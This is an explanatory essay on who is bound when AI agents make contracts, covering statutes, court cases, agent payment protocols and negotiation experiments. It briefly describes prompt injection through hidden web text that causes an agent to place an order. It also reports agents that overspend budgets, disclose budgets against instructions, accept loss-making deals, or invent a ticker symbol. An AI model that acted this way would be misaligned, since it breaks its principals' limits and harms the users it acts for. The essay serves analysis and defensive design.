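Courts dealt with automated decisions well before legislatures wrote rules for them. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a driver had an accident after his car insurance had lapsed. He then paid the overdue premium, and State Farm's computer reinstated the policy from a date before the accident. State Farm argued that a computer's mistake should not bind it. A US federal appeals court disagreed, because employees' errors had led to the reinstatement and the computer had only followed its program.

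That reasoning fits an EDI system but fits a language model less well, because nobody wrote instructions for the particular sentences the model produces. The result in *Bockhorst* is still easy to defend on other grounds. State Farm chose to send reinstatements without having a person check them and saved money by doing so, while the driver had no control over that choice.

UETA turned this approach into a general rule. Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or respond to one, "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters explained in a comment that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.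 In a comment on section 9, they gave the example of a computer that orders goods when stock runs low, and treated the order as the act of the person whose computer placed it.

The drafters assumed that electronic agents would stay within preset programming, but thought that agents with "the ability to act autonomously, and not just automatically" might emerge during the life of the act. Courts could then interpret the definition to take account of these new abilities. An AI agent that buys pencils without asking anyone already falls within the words of section 2(6), so a court would hardly need to reinterpret them. It remains an open question whether the reasons behind the rule still apply.

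The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define that phrase, so courts have to look elsewhere for a rule of attribution, usually in UETA or the common law. E-SIGN therefore adds little to a dispute over whether an order counts as a party's own act.

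Article 12 of the UN convention on electronic communications in international contracts (2005) prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed each automated step or the final result, but it likewise does not identify the parties. This gap seldom caused difficulty in 2005, because a company usually ran its own ordering system or paid someone to run it. It causes more difficulty now that a small shop can use an agent sold by one company and built on a model trained by another.

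### The Model Law on Automated Contracting

The Czech government prompted the UN's work on this problem in 2018, when it proposed that UNCITRAL's secretariat monitor legal developments in AI and smart contracts. After several years of study, a working group spent three sessions in 2022 and 2023 turning principles from the older texts into new provisions. UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting by consensus in July 2024.

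UNCITRAL (2025) explains in the guide published with the Model Law that the text avoids the words "autonomous" and "decision" so as not to suggest that software has a will of its own. The text instead refers to an *automated system* that carries out *actions*, such as sending an offer. The definition covers systems that can act without "necessary" review by a person, so a company cannot take its agent outside the law just by having someone supervise it. The definition also expressly covers non-deterministic systems, which can respond to the same input in different ways.

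Article 5 extends the rule in the 2005 convention. A court cannot deny effect to a contract, or to a single action such as an acceptance, only because no person reviewed it. A party can still object on other grounds. For example, the shops could rely on a clause in their agreement that required a human to approve the order.

Article 7 supplies the missing rule on attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated actions, that procedure applies. The shops and the manufacturer might agree to treat what the shops' agent writes as the shops' act only if it is a commit message with the shops' digital signature. The parties can put the procedure in a contract between them, such as the EDI agreement the guide mentions, or accept a platform's rules that contain one.

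Without an agreed procedure, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Users cannot avoid attribution just because the outcome was unexpected, although they may have other defences, including one in the optional article 8. Attribution links the order for 24,000 pencils to the shops, but ordinary contract law determines whether the shops have to pay.

It is not always obvious who "uses" a system. The older UN texts assumed that companies programmed or operated their own systems, or had someone do it for them. According to the guide, the new text assumes that parties also use systems that third parties operate, and that they may have little control over the programming. The guide therefore recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action and lists factors that may be relevant:

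- who deployed the system
- who controlled its settings and the particular action
- who benefited from the action
- the nature and purpose of the contract
- trade customs and the parties' past practice

Suppose the shops subscribe to a purchasing agent from a software company, which rents a model from an AI developer. The shops told the agent to buy pencils, set its budget and will receive the pencils. The software company wrote the agent's standing instructions and the developer trained the model, so both had more influence than the shops over how the agent bargains, but neither wanted to buy pencils. Most of the factors suggest that the shops are the party to the contract, as the manufacturer would expect.

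The factors are less helpful if a marketplace provides a single agent that negotiates for both sides. The marketplace runs the agent and earns a fee, while the buyer and seller both use the agent to make a deal. A court could attribute the offer to one party and the acceptance to the other, but it might be hard to tell from the record which party the agent was acting for at each step. The marketplace should set out in its rules how the agent's actions are attributed, and those rules would then take priority under article 7.

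The rule concerns only the user's position towards the other party. If the software company's agent performed badly, the shops may have a claim against that company under other law. But they would still have to deal with the manufacturer first, and their subscription contract might limit what they can recover.

The two meanings of attribution can lead to different results, as four versions of the pencil order illustrate:

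| What happened | Did the order come from the shops? | Is it the shops' act under article 7? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copied the shops' password and placed the order from another computer | No, although an agreed security procedure may still put the loss on the shops | No, because the shops did not use the thief's system |
| The shops' agent misread its instructions and ordered ten times too many | Yes | Yes, even though nobody expected it |
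| Hidden text on a web page caused the shops' agent to place the order | Yes | Probably, so the shops would need a defence based on error or fraud |
| A marketplace's agent placed the order on the shops' instructions | It came from the marketplace's server | Probably, because the shops used the agent to buy |

The case in the third row is the most troubling. The person who wrote the hidden text did roughly what the thief did, but through the shops' own agent. A security procedure cannot catch this, because the order carries a genuine signature. UNCITRAL's guide lists third-party interference among the problems article 8 covers, but countries may leave that article out.

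### Which countries have enacted it

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law by late 2026, but the evidence is incomplete because UNCITRAL's September 1 overview of enactments (UNCITRAL, 2026) has no column for it. Slow adoption would not be surprising, since the UN recommended the law only two years earlier. More than 90 states had enacted the 1996 Model Law by 2024, but they had almost three decades to do so.

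Countries can also update their statutes without it. *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which the Parliament of Mauritius passed in May, removes the term "electronic agent" and introduces "automated message system". Its rule on automated contracts closely follows article 12 of the 2005 convention, and the amendments contain nothing like article 7. The act takes effect only when the government fixes a date.

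Two projects may speed up adoption. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt the newer UN model laws, including this one. UNCITRAL's secretariat is combining the UN's texts on electronic commerce into one. In a note, it suggests replacing the 1996 rule on programmed systems with the 2024 rule on attribution, and perhaps applying the new rule beyond contracts.

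Until countries share a rule, the answer may depend on which national law governs the contract. Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that differences between national laws hold back the use of AI in cross-border trade, because companies need to know that declarations issued by an AI system are legally valid. For most orders, the practical difference is probably small, because a court whose law lacks article 7 can still reach the same result through general contract law.

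### What courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known ruling on AI and attribution concerned a refund of a few hundred dollars. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

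In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on that site. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

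Air Canada had provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any, because a rule that depends on whose website a customer is using applies equally to a simple script and a language model. *Moffatt* is well known, but its authority on contracts is limited. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which concerns careless false statements, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had changed the terms of the ticket. The tribunal also handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

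Courts in newer cases mostly agree that the program is not a separate party, but they have reached different results. The German court in Hamm held the medical practice liable for what its chatbot told patients, while the Hangzhou court did not make the developer pay the money its system had promised. The results are compatible if attribution depends on what the company deployed the system to do, as the words "for that purpose" in article 7 suggest. The practice put its chatbot online to tell patients about its services, while the Chinese developer never offered its system as a way to obtain money from the company.

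In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), job applicants claimed that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. A federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software, because they had delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates. The agent in this theory is the software company, which can have legal duties and pay damages. The ruling came early in the case and concerned employment law, but a similar argument could one day apply to a company that runs purchasing agents for its customers.

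### Is the program a tool, an agent or a person?

These statutes and cases reflect a dispute about what an AI agent is in law. The simplest view, found in UNCITRAL's guide and the comments to UETA, is that it is a tool. If the shops use an AI agent to buy pencils, the order is theirs, just as if they had typed it themselves.

This view protects people who deal with the agent. The manufacturer does not have to investigate how the software works or who trained the model. It also puts the risk on the shops, which chose the agent and can reduce the risk by limiting its budget, testing it or no longer using it.

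The main difficulty with treating an AI agent as an ordinary tool is that it can choose its user's words, whereas a typewriter prints the price that its user typed. An agent might offer the manufacturer an exclusive contract for next year, although nobody at the shops had considered one. Treating that offer as something the shops intended seems like a fiction.

Supporters can reply that contract law has never required people to intend each term. The café owner did not intend the small print, but she intended to sign, and the seller could rely on that. Similarly, the shops intended to let their agent make deals, and under the objective test the manufacturer can rely on what their conduct reasonably conveyed. But unlike the café owner, the shops could not have read the terms beforehand, because their agent had not yet written them. The shops are more like someone who signs a blank order form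 and gives it to an assistant to fill in.

An assistant who fills in a form is an agent in the legal sense, and Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could treat some programs the same way. The program would bind its user if it acted within its actual or apparent authority, and otherwise usually would not. A court could then ask whether the shops had given the manufacturer reason to believe that their agent could agree to an exclusive contract, without having to pretend that the shops intended the contract.

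The agency theory has the advantage of rules that courts have developed over centuries for someone who makes choices on another person's behalf. A tool has no authority to exceed, so under the tool theory, courts have to handle a surprising contract through the law of mistake or special rules such as article 8.

But an agent in law has to be a person who agrees to act for the principal. A program cannot agree in that sense, owe its user loyalty, or pay for its errors. A human agent who claims authority they do not have can be liable to the other party for the loss, but if the shops' program exceeds its authority, the manufacturer cannot collect anything from the program.

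Chopra and White point out that the law has not always required agents to have full legal status. In Roman law, enslaved people could make contracts that bound their enslavers, although the law did not treat them as persons. In modern common law, a child too young to make a binding contract can still make one for an adult. The manufacturer would often be no worse off than if it had dealt with a human agent who had no money. These replies show that a legislature could adopt the theory, but not that courts may already do so. The *Restatement* still classes programs as instruments.

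Courts may be able to get much of the benefit without changing the program's status. They can keep treating the order as the shops' act and borrow from agency law the requirement that the manufacturer's belief in the deal be reasonable. The Model Law leaves room for this because, according to its guide, article 7 does not displace the law of agency.

A more radical proposal would make the AI system itself, or a company it runs, a party to the contract. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying whether the most sophisticated robots could have the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year, and by 2020 the Parliament no longer supported it. Utah went further in 2024 and barred its government from recognising AI as a legal person.

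Delaware, where many American companies have their legal home, is considering a version of the idea. A draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new form of business called an artificial intelligence company, within a supervised trial programme. An AI agent would manage the company day to day. At the agent's direction, the company could own property, take on obligations and sue in its own name, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported in June that the bill would probably reach legislators in 2027.

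Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, the head of the legal AI company Norm Ai, defended the proposal in Fortune (2026), arguing that a legal entity would provide "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains that they would rather bring autonomous commerce into established law than prohibit it. Nay is not neutral, because Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework. Still, the argument has some force. If an AI system runs a business for months and its owners rarely intervene, a registered company with its own accounts would be easier to sue than a group of users, developers and investors who blame one another.

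Knowing which company to sue is of little use to the manufacturer if that company has no money. Suppose the shops set up such a company with $500, and its agent orders $5,280 worth of pencils. If the deal goes wrong, the manufacturer may be able to collect only the $500, whereas under the tool theory it could sue the shops. Jenkins (2026) objects that the proposal is meant to shield owners from liability for what their AI agents do, and notes that the legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts the shield would work. Owners would gain less from the new form than they expect if Lipton is right, but if the shield works, people who deal with these companies would need some other protection.

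Supporters could answer that ordinary companies raise the same problem. Legislators could require an AI company to hold a minimum amount of money or buy insurance, and sellers could demand payment in advance, as they often do with new customers. Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay point out that earlier company forms were controversial before they became common.

Even if the artificial intelligence company were a legal entity with the program as its manager, a court would still need a rule that attributes the program's messages to the company. The tool theory already supplies that rule. If the company bought pencils on behalf of the shops, it could also be their agent in the full legal sense. If it had authority to place the order, the shops would then owe the $5,280 themselves.

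## How can the other side know what an agent is authorised to agree to?

A seller who gets an order from a purchasing manager can consider the manager's job title, compare the order with earlier ones, or telephone the company. An order from a program gives the seller less evidence that it is authorised. EDI partners therefore agreed in advance on what each computer could order, and each company could check its own orders before sending them.

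### Limits in EDI

Both companies could see some of the limits. The appendix to the ABA agreement listed the documents that counted, and the ABA commentary suggests also naming which company may send each one. Prices and quantities often came from a contract that people had already negotiated. The commentary points out that companies can easily check whether a message falls outside "negotiated contractual limits". If the contract allowed the shops to buy up to 50,000 pencils a year at 22 cents each, the manufacturer's program could add up their orders and stop any order that took them over the total or had the wrong price.

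Other limits were internal, and the seller never saw them. The shops might program their system to release orders of up to $5,000 and hold larger ones for a manager. The system would compare each order's total with the limit before sending it, so no seller could argue for an exception. The ABA drafters advised companies moving to EDI to review who could release purchase orders and approve payments. They twice told lawyers to make sure that controls set the level of human approval for each document, because a computer could send nearly any document without a person's direct involvement.

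The manufacturer could usually ignore the shops' internal limits because the signature tied each order to the shops. If a $6,200 order got past a $5,000 limit, the error was in the shops' system.

### A cap that the seller cannot see

An AI agent's limits may be only a sentence in its instructions. Suppose the shops tell their agent to buy pencils for the spring term and "spend no more than $5,000". The model has to work out whether the limit includes delivery and whether it applies to each order or to the whole term, and the manufacturer cannot see the instruction.

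The manufacturer's agent then offers a good price on a larger quantity, and the two agents settle on 28,000 pencils for $6,200, including delivery. The shops' agent sends a valid commit message with the shops' signature to the manufacturer, which does not know about the cap.

Under the law of agency, the shops' agent had no actual authority to spend $6,200, but it probably had apparent authority. The shops gave it a signing key and let it negotiate with the manufacturer, and they may have paid for similar orders before. A private instruction does not reduce apparent authority if the manufacturer has no reason to know about it. The contract would therefore bind the shops at $6,200.

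An American court might not apply these rules directly, because the *Restatement* classes programs as instruments. It could reach the same result by treating the order as the shops' own act under UETA and the cap as a private thought, which carries little weight under the objective test. The law firm Proskauer discusses a similar case, in which a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent pays £250. Its lawyers think UETA makes the user responsible by default. The user might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the terms for early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did.

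If the manufacturer had known about the cap, though, it could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to spend $6,200, so the shops would have a strong case for refusing the deal. The manufacturer couldn't insist on a sale at $5,000 instead, because nobody agreed to that price. But if the shops found out what had happened and kept the pencils anyway, they would ratify the contract (approve it afterwards) and owe the full $6,200.

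The outcome is less certain if the manufacturer didn't know about the cap but could easily have checked. Sellers do not normally have to investigate every buyer, though they cannot ignore warning signs, such as an order ten times the usual size. If the shops attached a signed spending limit to each order, a court could well find that a seller who never looked at it had no reasonable belief in the agent's authority. That argument will become stronger if checking becomes easy and customary. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* advises providers of shopping agents to consider how outsiders perceive those agents, and to use protocols that communicate the limits of the agents' authority.

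A statement by the agent itself is less reliable. If the shops' agent writes "I can't go above $5,000" and later accepts $6,200, the manufacturer might conclude that the first message was a bluff, since human buyers often bluff about their budgets, but someone at the shops might instead have raised the limit. A careful seller would ask the shops to confirm the agent's limit.

Buyers also have a good reason to keep a budget secret. A seller who knows that the shops can pay $5,000 has little reason to accept $4,400. The shops could instead disclose an approval rule, telling all their suppliers that any order above $5,000 needs a second signature from a named manager. The manufacturer would then know that a $6,200 order with one signature was incomplete, without learning what the shops were willing to pay for pencils.

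### Do agents stay within their instructions?

Hidden limits matter more because agents don't always obey them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that systems built on language models can make mistakes, and researchers have seen agents go over their budgets in simulated negotiations. A small shop can't expect a limit written in a prompt to work as reliably as one in ordinary code.

An agent can also break an instruction by misreading it. In a hypothetical example from Proskauer's lawyers, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. In another, a user asks for shares in a company that isn't public, and the agent makes up a ticker symbol and buys shares in the company that uses it. A spending limit might stop the first purchase but not the second, because the agent could spend the amount the user intended on the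 wrong shares.

Providers of shopping agents use safeguards such as purchase size limits and confirmation prompts. Proskauer's lawyers warn that these protections could weaken as people come to want more speed, and that users who get used to an agent might approve its purchases without checking them carefully.

The simplest precaution is to give the agent a payment card with a $5,000 limit. This protects the shops' bank account, but the manufacturer learns nothing about the agent's authority before the card is declined, and even then it cannot tell whether the agent exceeded its authority or the buyer was short of money.

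### What a signed mandate proves

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives other companies more to check because it relies on *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorised. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure logins. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*.

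AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every AI agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection. In prompt injection, text that an agent reads, such as a web page, takes control of the agent.

If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase on an ordinary screen, and there is little doubt about the agent's authority. Most purchases may work this way for some time, since Mastercard reports that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously. If the user is away, the purchase of pencils would go through these steps:

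1. The shops' buyer describes the purchase, and the agent drafts two *open mandates*. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable items, quantities and sellers. The Payment Mandate sets a maximum amount, and can also restrict the card, the payee and the dates.
2. A screen that no AI model controls shows the contents to the buyer. After the buyer confirms them, for example with a fingerprint, the software signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so another program cannot use them.
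3. The agent puts together an order, and the manufacturer signs a record of its items and price.
4. The agent signs two *closed mandates* for that particular purchase. Both contain a digital fingerprint of the manufacturer's record, so nobody can attach them to a different order.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandates. If the signatures are valid and the total is within the maximum, it releases a payment token.
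6. The manufacturer checks the Checkout Mandates to see that the items, quantities and seller match what the buyer approved. It then starts the payment, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The manufacturer and the processor return signed receipts, which either side can use in a dispute.

An order for $6,200 would fail at the fifth step. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses AI for the rest of the job, so an agent cannot persuade anyone to make an exception. The checks resemble the coded limits in EDI, except that an outside company runs them.

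AP2 also largely keeps the budget secret. The maximum amount is in the Payment Mandate, which goes to the companies that handle the payment, while the manufacturer gets the list of items and approved sellers. But AP2 lets a seller process its own payments, and such a seller might see the maximum. The two sides would have settled the price by then, but the seller could use the information next time.

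AP2's designers wrote the threat analysis themselves and make fairly modest claims for it. They accept that a manipulated agent may choose a bad product, but argue that the limits cap the damage. Several questions remain open even when a mandate is valid.

**A failed payment does not necessarily cancel a contract.** If the agents had already agreed on $6,200, the manufacturer could argue that the shops still owed the money. This matters most for companies that buy on credit, because they may not pay until a month after delivery. They and their suppliers could agree that a commit message has no effect unless a mandate covers the full price.

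**The mandate covers only some of the terms.** Version 0.2 defines two kinds of limit for the Checkout Mandate, one on the sellers and one on the items. The manufacturer's signed record can include a returns policy, but the shops have no standard way to require one. The quantity has to match exactly. If the shops approved 20,000 pencils and the manufacturer offered a better price for 24,000, the agent would need a new approval. Developers can define further limits, and a seller whose system doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. This is safer than the Universal Commerce Protocol's approach of dropping unsupported extensions.

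**The numbers can still be ambiguous.** AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but an example in its documentation gives 100.50. A developer who followed that example might write 5000 for $5,000 and authorise only $50. The opposite mistake would be worse, because a program that read a limit of 500,000 cents as dollars would let the agent spend up to $500,000 in one payment.

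**A signature does not show that the signer had authority to commit the company.** A junior clerk's approval would look as valid as the finance director's unless the credential also recorded the limit of the clerk's authority. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign for the user, in which case the seller has to trust that the provider obtained the user's consent.

**A valid purchase can still break a total budget.** The agent might use one mandate to buy $4,000 worth of pencils from each of three sellers, and each order would pass a check against a $5,000 limit. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to sign overlapping purchases, and payment companies may reject them but don't have to. AP2 also defines a cumulative budget, which works only if someone keeps a running total.

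EMVCo (2026), which maintains technical standards for card payments, released a draft framework on September 1 that proposes "Intent Services", through which the companies involved in a payment could look up and update a shared record of what the consumer authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that these companies don't routinely exchange that information now. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases fit within the limit and the fourth exceeds it, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

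### What the card networks check

Before a seller considers what an agent may agree to, it has to know whom the agent represents. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, called this an unresolved question in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026).

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly addresses identity. An agent gets its own signing key after Visa vets it, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs each request it sends to a shop. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop rebuilds the signed text from details of the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came from an approved agent and that nobody altered it on the way.

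Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lists three things a shop needs to know: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific, authenticated user, and whether it has valid instructions to make the purchase. The signature is good evidence of the first, and the protocol also carries data that helps the shop recognise the customer. The third is harder to establish. According to Visa, the "agent intent" in the signed message indicates that a trusted agent intends to look at or buy a particular product. That does not show that the user would allow the agent to pay $6,200.

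In March 2026, Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, a specification that addresses the instructions more directly. Mastercard developed it with Google to work alongside AP2. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) announced that Mastercard would build the specification into Agent Pay, its system for payments by AI agents, in the following months.

Mastercard's draft *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of three signed credentials. A credential provider signs the first, which identifies the user and lasts about a year. The user's device signs the second, which sets the agent's limits and lasts from 24 hours to 30 days if the agent is to shop alone. The agent signs the third, which covers a single purchase and expires after about five minutes. As in AP2, the payment details go to the card network and the checkout details go to the seller.

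The expiry dates solve a problem that agency law handles awkwardly. If a company dismisses its purchasing manager, suppliers who haven't heard the news may still be able to rely on the manager's apparent authority. A seller who receives an expired mandate can see that the agent's permission has ended. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. A company would still need a quick way to cancel a 30-day mandate if its agent misbehaved.

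### Does a mandate help if the instruction is vague?

People often give instructions that no program can check. The shops might ask their agent to get enough pencils for the spring term at a sensible price. Before anyone can sign a mandate, the agent has to turn this into figures, perhaps 28,000 pencils for up to $6,500. AP2 requires the agent to tell the user what it thinks they want, and the user must approve it.

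The mandate is most useful at this point, though it protects the seller more reliably than the buyer. A buyer who notices that 28,000 pencils would last two years can correct the figure before any seller relies on it. If the buyer approves it without reading, the manufacturer has a signed record of authority to spend $6,500, and the shops will find it hard to argue that they meant something else.

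Many instructions are precise in some respects and vague in others. The first three examples below are from Mastercard, AP2 and Proskauer:

| Instruction | What software can check | What the agent has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse | The total and the seller | Which racket, and how many balls |
| Two concert tickets near the main stage, for up to $1,000 | The number of tickets and the total | Which seats are near enough |
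| A hotel room in New York City for a conference | Little, unless the user adds a price and approved hotels | How far from the conference the hotel can be |
| Enough pencils for the spring term, at a sensible price | Nothing until someone supplies figures | The quantity and the price |

In Proskauer's example, the user wants to stay near a conference in lower Manhattan, but the agent books a cheaper room in Queens. A mandate for any hotel in the city under $300 a night would cover that booking. It would help the hotel prove that the agent had authority, but it would not stop the agent from booking a room far from the conference.

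An agent can sometimes make a vague preference enforceable by choosing a specific product. Fourez mentions that people might ask an agent to buy an item in the right size. But Verifiable Intent treats brand, colour and size as background information, while software enforces the amount, the payee and the seller. If each size has its own item number, the mandate can list the right one, but nothing similar works for preferences such as "comfortable" or "good value".

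Agency law gives buyers another reason to be precise. A human agent's actual authority extends to what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. If an assistant told to buy "enough pencils" could reasonably have ordered 28,000, the order was within the assistant's actual authority, and the seller wouldn't need to rely on apparent authority. If courts apply the same test to AI agents, they will probably have to ask how a reasonable assistant would have read the instruction, because what a model understood is hard to establish. A vague instruction could then give the agent more authority than the user intended.

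A merchant that doubts what the user wanted can use AP2 to bring the user back to confirm the purchase, for example if the request was not for a specific product. The manufacturer might do this for a first order of 28,000 pencils, though it might lose the sale to a competitor that accepts the mandate immediately.

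## How do language models behave when they negotiate for someone?

A signed mandate can cap what an agent spends, but it doesn't make the agent good at bargaining for a price below the cap. EDI programs never had to bargain, because they sent prices that people had already agreed on. The best way to learn how an AI agent will behave is to run many negotiations and study the results, and researchers have now run more than a hundred thousand. In most of these experiments, nobody delivered any goods or could sue over a bad deal, and newer models have since replaced many of the models tested. A pattern that appears in several experiments, across different generations of models, is therefore better evidence than a percentage from any single experiment.

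### Budgets and losing deals

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over 50 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 120% of the retail price down to 80% of the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both sides, so the agents should have ended the negotiation without one.

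All nine models sometimes agreed to pay more than their budget allowed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the other seven in 0.4% to 4.8%. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5 were also the most likely to sell below cost. No model overspent when its budget was at least the retail price, so buyers with the least money were most at risk.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models on a harder problem in 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. They have to agree on a quantity and a single payment for the whole order. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. If demand is low and the buyer orders 40 units, the seller needs at least 1,200 to cover its costs. The buyer can expect to take in about 2,160 rather than the full 2,400, because demand will sometimes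 fall short of 40. Both sides can expect a profit from any payment between 1,200 and 2,160.

The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time. But the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, despite instructions to refuse them. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max).

Performance may depend on the type of limit as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini was in the weakest group, but it had the best record on budgets in the test by Zhu and colleagues. Comparing a price with a budget takes one step, while working out whether an order will make a profit takes several.

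An EDI system with a spending rule would have prevented nearly all of these deals. A company can easily put the same rule between an AI agent and its signing key. The seller only has to check that the payment covers the cost of production. The buyer's check takes more work because it depends on a demand forecast that someone has to keep up to date.

Fixed fields would not have caught every error. In four contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit in the field for the total payment. This resembles the confusion over whether HB2 means a pencil or a box of pencils. Only checking whether the total is plausible would reveal the model's error.

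### Paying too much within the budget

An agent can stay within its budget and still overpay. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers' agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller's agent asked about the budget early in the conversation. Many buyers' agents revealed it, although they had been told not to unless necessary, and the seller's agent then raised its price towards that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not overpay in this way.

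The agents also bargained less when they had more to spend. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest, because agents with plenty of money tended to accept any price below their limit. If the school shops will pay up to $5,000 for pencils but hope to pay $4,400, they should probably give their agent only the lower figure, as a target, and set the higher one as a limit in the payment software.

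Opening prices have a similar effect. In *AgoraBench*, a set of bargaining tests described in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), sellers' agents opened at either $550 or $520 for a camera. The higher opening price generally led to a higher final price, and the average final price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer. The first number in a negotiation influences people too, but a seller with thousands of automated conversations can test which opening price works best.

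Researchers now study how much agents should know about each other. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes trade, bargaining and auction experiments that vary what each agent learns about the other side. The models include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

EDI would have prevented the overpayment, because a purchase order has no place for a seller to ask about the buyer's budget and the price comes from a contract or a price list. But the buyer also gives up any chance of a better price. If the contract sets the price at 22 cents a pencil, the program will pay 22 cents even when the manufacturer has too much stock and would accept 19.

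### Friendly and forceful negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues studied how an agent's style affects its results. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, which produced about 120,000 negotiations. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and a focus on self-interest).

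Warm agents reached more deals. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides can gain by trading one term for another, they also earned more points overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more.

The best all-round agent prepared for each negotiation by working out its goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities, as its instructions required. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors, and the other agents rated it among the most pleasant to deal with.

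The entrants chose their own wording, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways. The results also come from a single small model. They still suggest that a company has to decide what it wants from its agent. A supplier that needs to sell perishable goods today may prefer a warm agent, while a buyer with many alternatives can risk losing some deals.

A purchase order has no tone, so a buyer using EDI could not lose a sale by being blunt or give away money by being agreeable. But the buyer also could not learn through EDI that the manufacturer would charge less for two smaller deliveries. Trades of that kind made the deals in the lease and job negotiations worth more to both sides.

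### Stronger and weaker models

Two companies may also use models of different quality. Zhu and colleagues compared pairings of models on the 39 cases in which every pairing they examined reached a deal. Compared with DeepSeek-R1 playing both sides, the average price was 14.1% lower when GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1 and 2.1% higher when GPT-3.5 bought from it. The average price was above $1.2 million in every pairing because the products included property, so a few expensive items may account for much of the difference.

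An experiment with real belongings gave a similar result. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents based on its model Claude trade for them for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

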